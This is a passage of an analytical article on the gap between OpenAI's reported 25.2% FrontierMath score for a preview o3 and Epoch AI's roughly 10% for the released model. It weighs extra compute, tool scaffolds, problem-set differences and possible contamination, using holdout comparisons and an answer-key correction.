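A majority vote would give a lower score. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in 20. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. But it will typically produce the right answer only once or twice, which is usually too few to win a vote.

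Even by this generous count, GPT-5's score rose by a factor of only 1.6 and the agent's by 1.8, while the light part of o3's bar was more than three times as high as the dark part. Weaker models have more room to improve. Across Epoch's 20 runs, o4-mini solved 33% of the problems at least once, about twice its score on a single run. The preview o3 may have gained still more from repetition, but voting alone is unlikely to have tripled its score. OpenAI probably also let it reason for longer on each attempt.

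The effect of the scaffold is harder to judge because it is unclear which tools, if any, the preview o3 had. A scaffold with looser limits on running programs than Epoch's would help with problems that need heavy computation. Other tools can help too. ChatGPT agent solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch's records had solved, and Epoch thought web search was the likely reason, since some of the problems depend on obscure knowledge.

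### A different set of problems

The choice of problems cannot account for the whole gap. Even if all 29 of the released o3's correct answers were to problems from the older set, its score on that set would be 29 out of 180, or 16%. This assumes that OpenAI and Epoch each scored a single run, and that the final collection of 300 problems (290 private and ten public) includes all 180 older ones.

Epoch's private test leaves out the ten public problems, which may have been among the 180. If they were, and o3 would have solved all ten, its score would rise to 39 out of 180, or 22%. Chance could explain the remaining gap of about three points. But the 22% figure assumes that o3 failed all of the roughly 120 private problems outside the older set, which is very hard to believe. Epoch's score is public only as "around 10%", but the rounding hardly matters because each additional correct answer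 would add only about half a point.

OpenAI's 25.2% may not come from a single run on exactly 180 problems, because 45 correct answers would give 25.0% and 46 would give 25.6%. The company may have averaged several runs or left out some problems.

The o3-mini results are further evidence against this explanation. OpenAI reported that the model solved more than 28% of the problems in Tier 3, the hardest part of the original collection. Epoch measured only 11% across all three tiers, and found that o3-mini at its medium setting did much better on Tier 1 than on the harder two. A larger share of easy problems in OpenAI's set would have raised the model's overall score, but not its Tier 3 score.

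### The case for contamination

Compute alone can explain the gap, but OpenAI's access may still have raised its score. The company had most of the solutions, and even if it kept its verbal promise not to train on them, it could have used the test to choose between versions of a model. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about how much this access would help. One called FrontierMath a golden opportunity to check a system that grades a model's reasoning. Another replied that OpenAI could set aside some of its own problems for that, or hire mathematicians to write new ones.

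Picking the luckiest version of a model would not have been enough to explain the gap between the two scores. If OpenAI had ten versions of o3 that would each average 10% on tests of 180 problems, their scores would vary by chance with a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the best of the ten would typically score 13 or 14%. Months of adjusting a model to do well on these problems could raise the score further, because the model would actually get better at this kind of problem.

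Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had done anything like this. In a statement that a forum user named bruce reprinted in January 2025, he wrote that FrontierMath data had not guided the development of o1 or o3 "at all". He said OpenAI had not trained on the problems, on anything derived from or inspired by them, or on data aimed at the test. He also said it had downloaded FrontierMath long after finalizing its training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce.

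The denial covers training directly on the problems, generating similar ones, which Marcus had asked about, and selecting a favourable version. It comes from an interested party, and outsiders cannot check it, but it is specific enough that colleagues with access to the records could contradict it.

The dates also support it. The 180-problem version has 26 November 2024 in its name, 24 days before the livestream. meemi, who had posted the second-hand claim that OpenAI used the problems for validation, later noted that work on them had begun only around September. That left little time for them to influence o3. meemi wrote that if McAleese was right, it had been wrong to spread the rumour. But meemi still expected OpenAI to use FrontierMath to develop later models, and wondered why else such a test would be valuable to it.

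The economist Paul Romer wrote in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that Glazer, who trusted the score, was naive to think OpenAI had no incentive to lie. He argued that scientists who lie lose their careers, but that a technology company may need a lie to last only until it has beaten its competitors. This is a good reason not to rely on OpenAI's word, but Romer offered no evidence that the company had lied about o3.

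Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow Epoch to test o3 independently. Epoch tested it three months later, but has not published the test Glazer had promised, on problems OpenAI had never seen.

Epoch's lower score for the released o3 doesn't settle whether the earlier version was contaminated. A contaminated model would have kept much of its advantage in Epoch's test, but OpenAI might have trained the released version separately on clean data, which would have lowered its score. The score would also have fallen if both versions were clean and the released one used less compute.

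Epoch's correction of the answer key in June 2026 is more informative. A model that had memorised the old answers would have scored points on faulty problems and then lost many of them after the correction. Instead, the scores of the released o3 and GPT-5 rose steeply, so neither model can have memorised many of the faulty answers. This doesn't exclude subtler uses of the test, and the preview o3 never took the corrected version.

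### Problems that OpenAI could not see

A better way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on problems whose solutions Epoch withholds. Epoch does not appear to have published this comparison for o3 or o3-mini. At least one reader thought it had, because the name of Epoch's main dataset includes the word "private". That dataset is not public, but OpenAI has most of it.

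Epoch AI has published such results for three later OpenAI models, all on the uncorrected test. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5 Pro, which count problems solved in either of two runs. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives those for GPT-5.2 Pro, and a later post gives those for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Model | Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch withholds the solutions |
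|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI did not have, the opposite of what contamination would produce. The withheld problems may be easier, and a Google or Anthropic model's scores on the same two groups would help test this. The groups are also small, and the errors in the old test may not have been evenly spread between them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch later corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven.

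On Tiers 1–3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the withheld problems. Epoch found that this difference, about 1.3 standard errors, was not statistically significant. But with only 53 withheld problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +25 points, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable advantage.

Before Epoch had finished the holdout set, Romer also objected to this comparison because OpenAI would receive the statements of the withheld problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them. OpenAI does have the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, so any benefit it drew from the statements alone would raise both scores equally. The objection is weaker for Tier 4, where Epoch also withholds the statements of the 20 problems, although OpenAI's servers process them whenever Epoch tests an OpenAI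 model.

Google's Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro both passed 25% on the uncorrected test. This shows that a developer didn't need the solutions to score that high, although Google had most of an extra year.

OpenAI has sometimes led its competitors on FrontierMath, but not by a suspicious margin. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 51.7% for GPT-5.5 on Tiers 1–3, eight points higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 13 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line.
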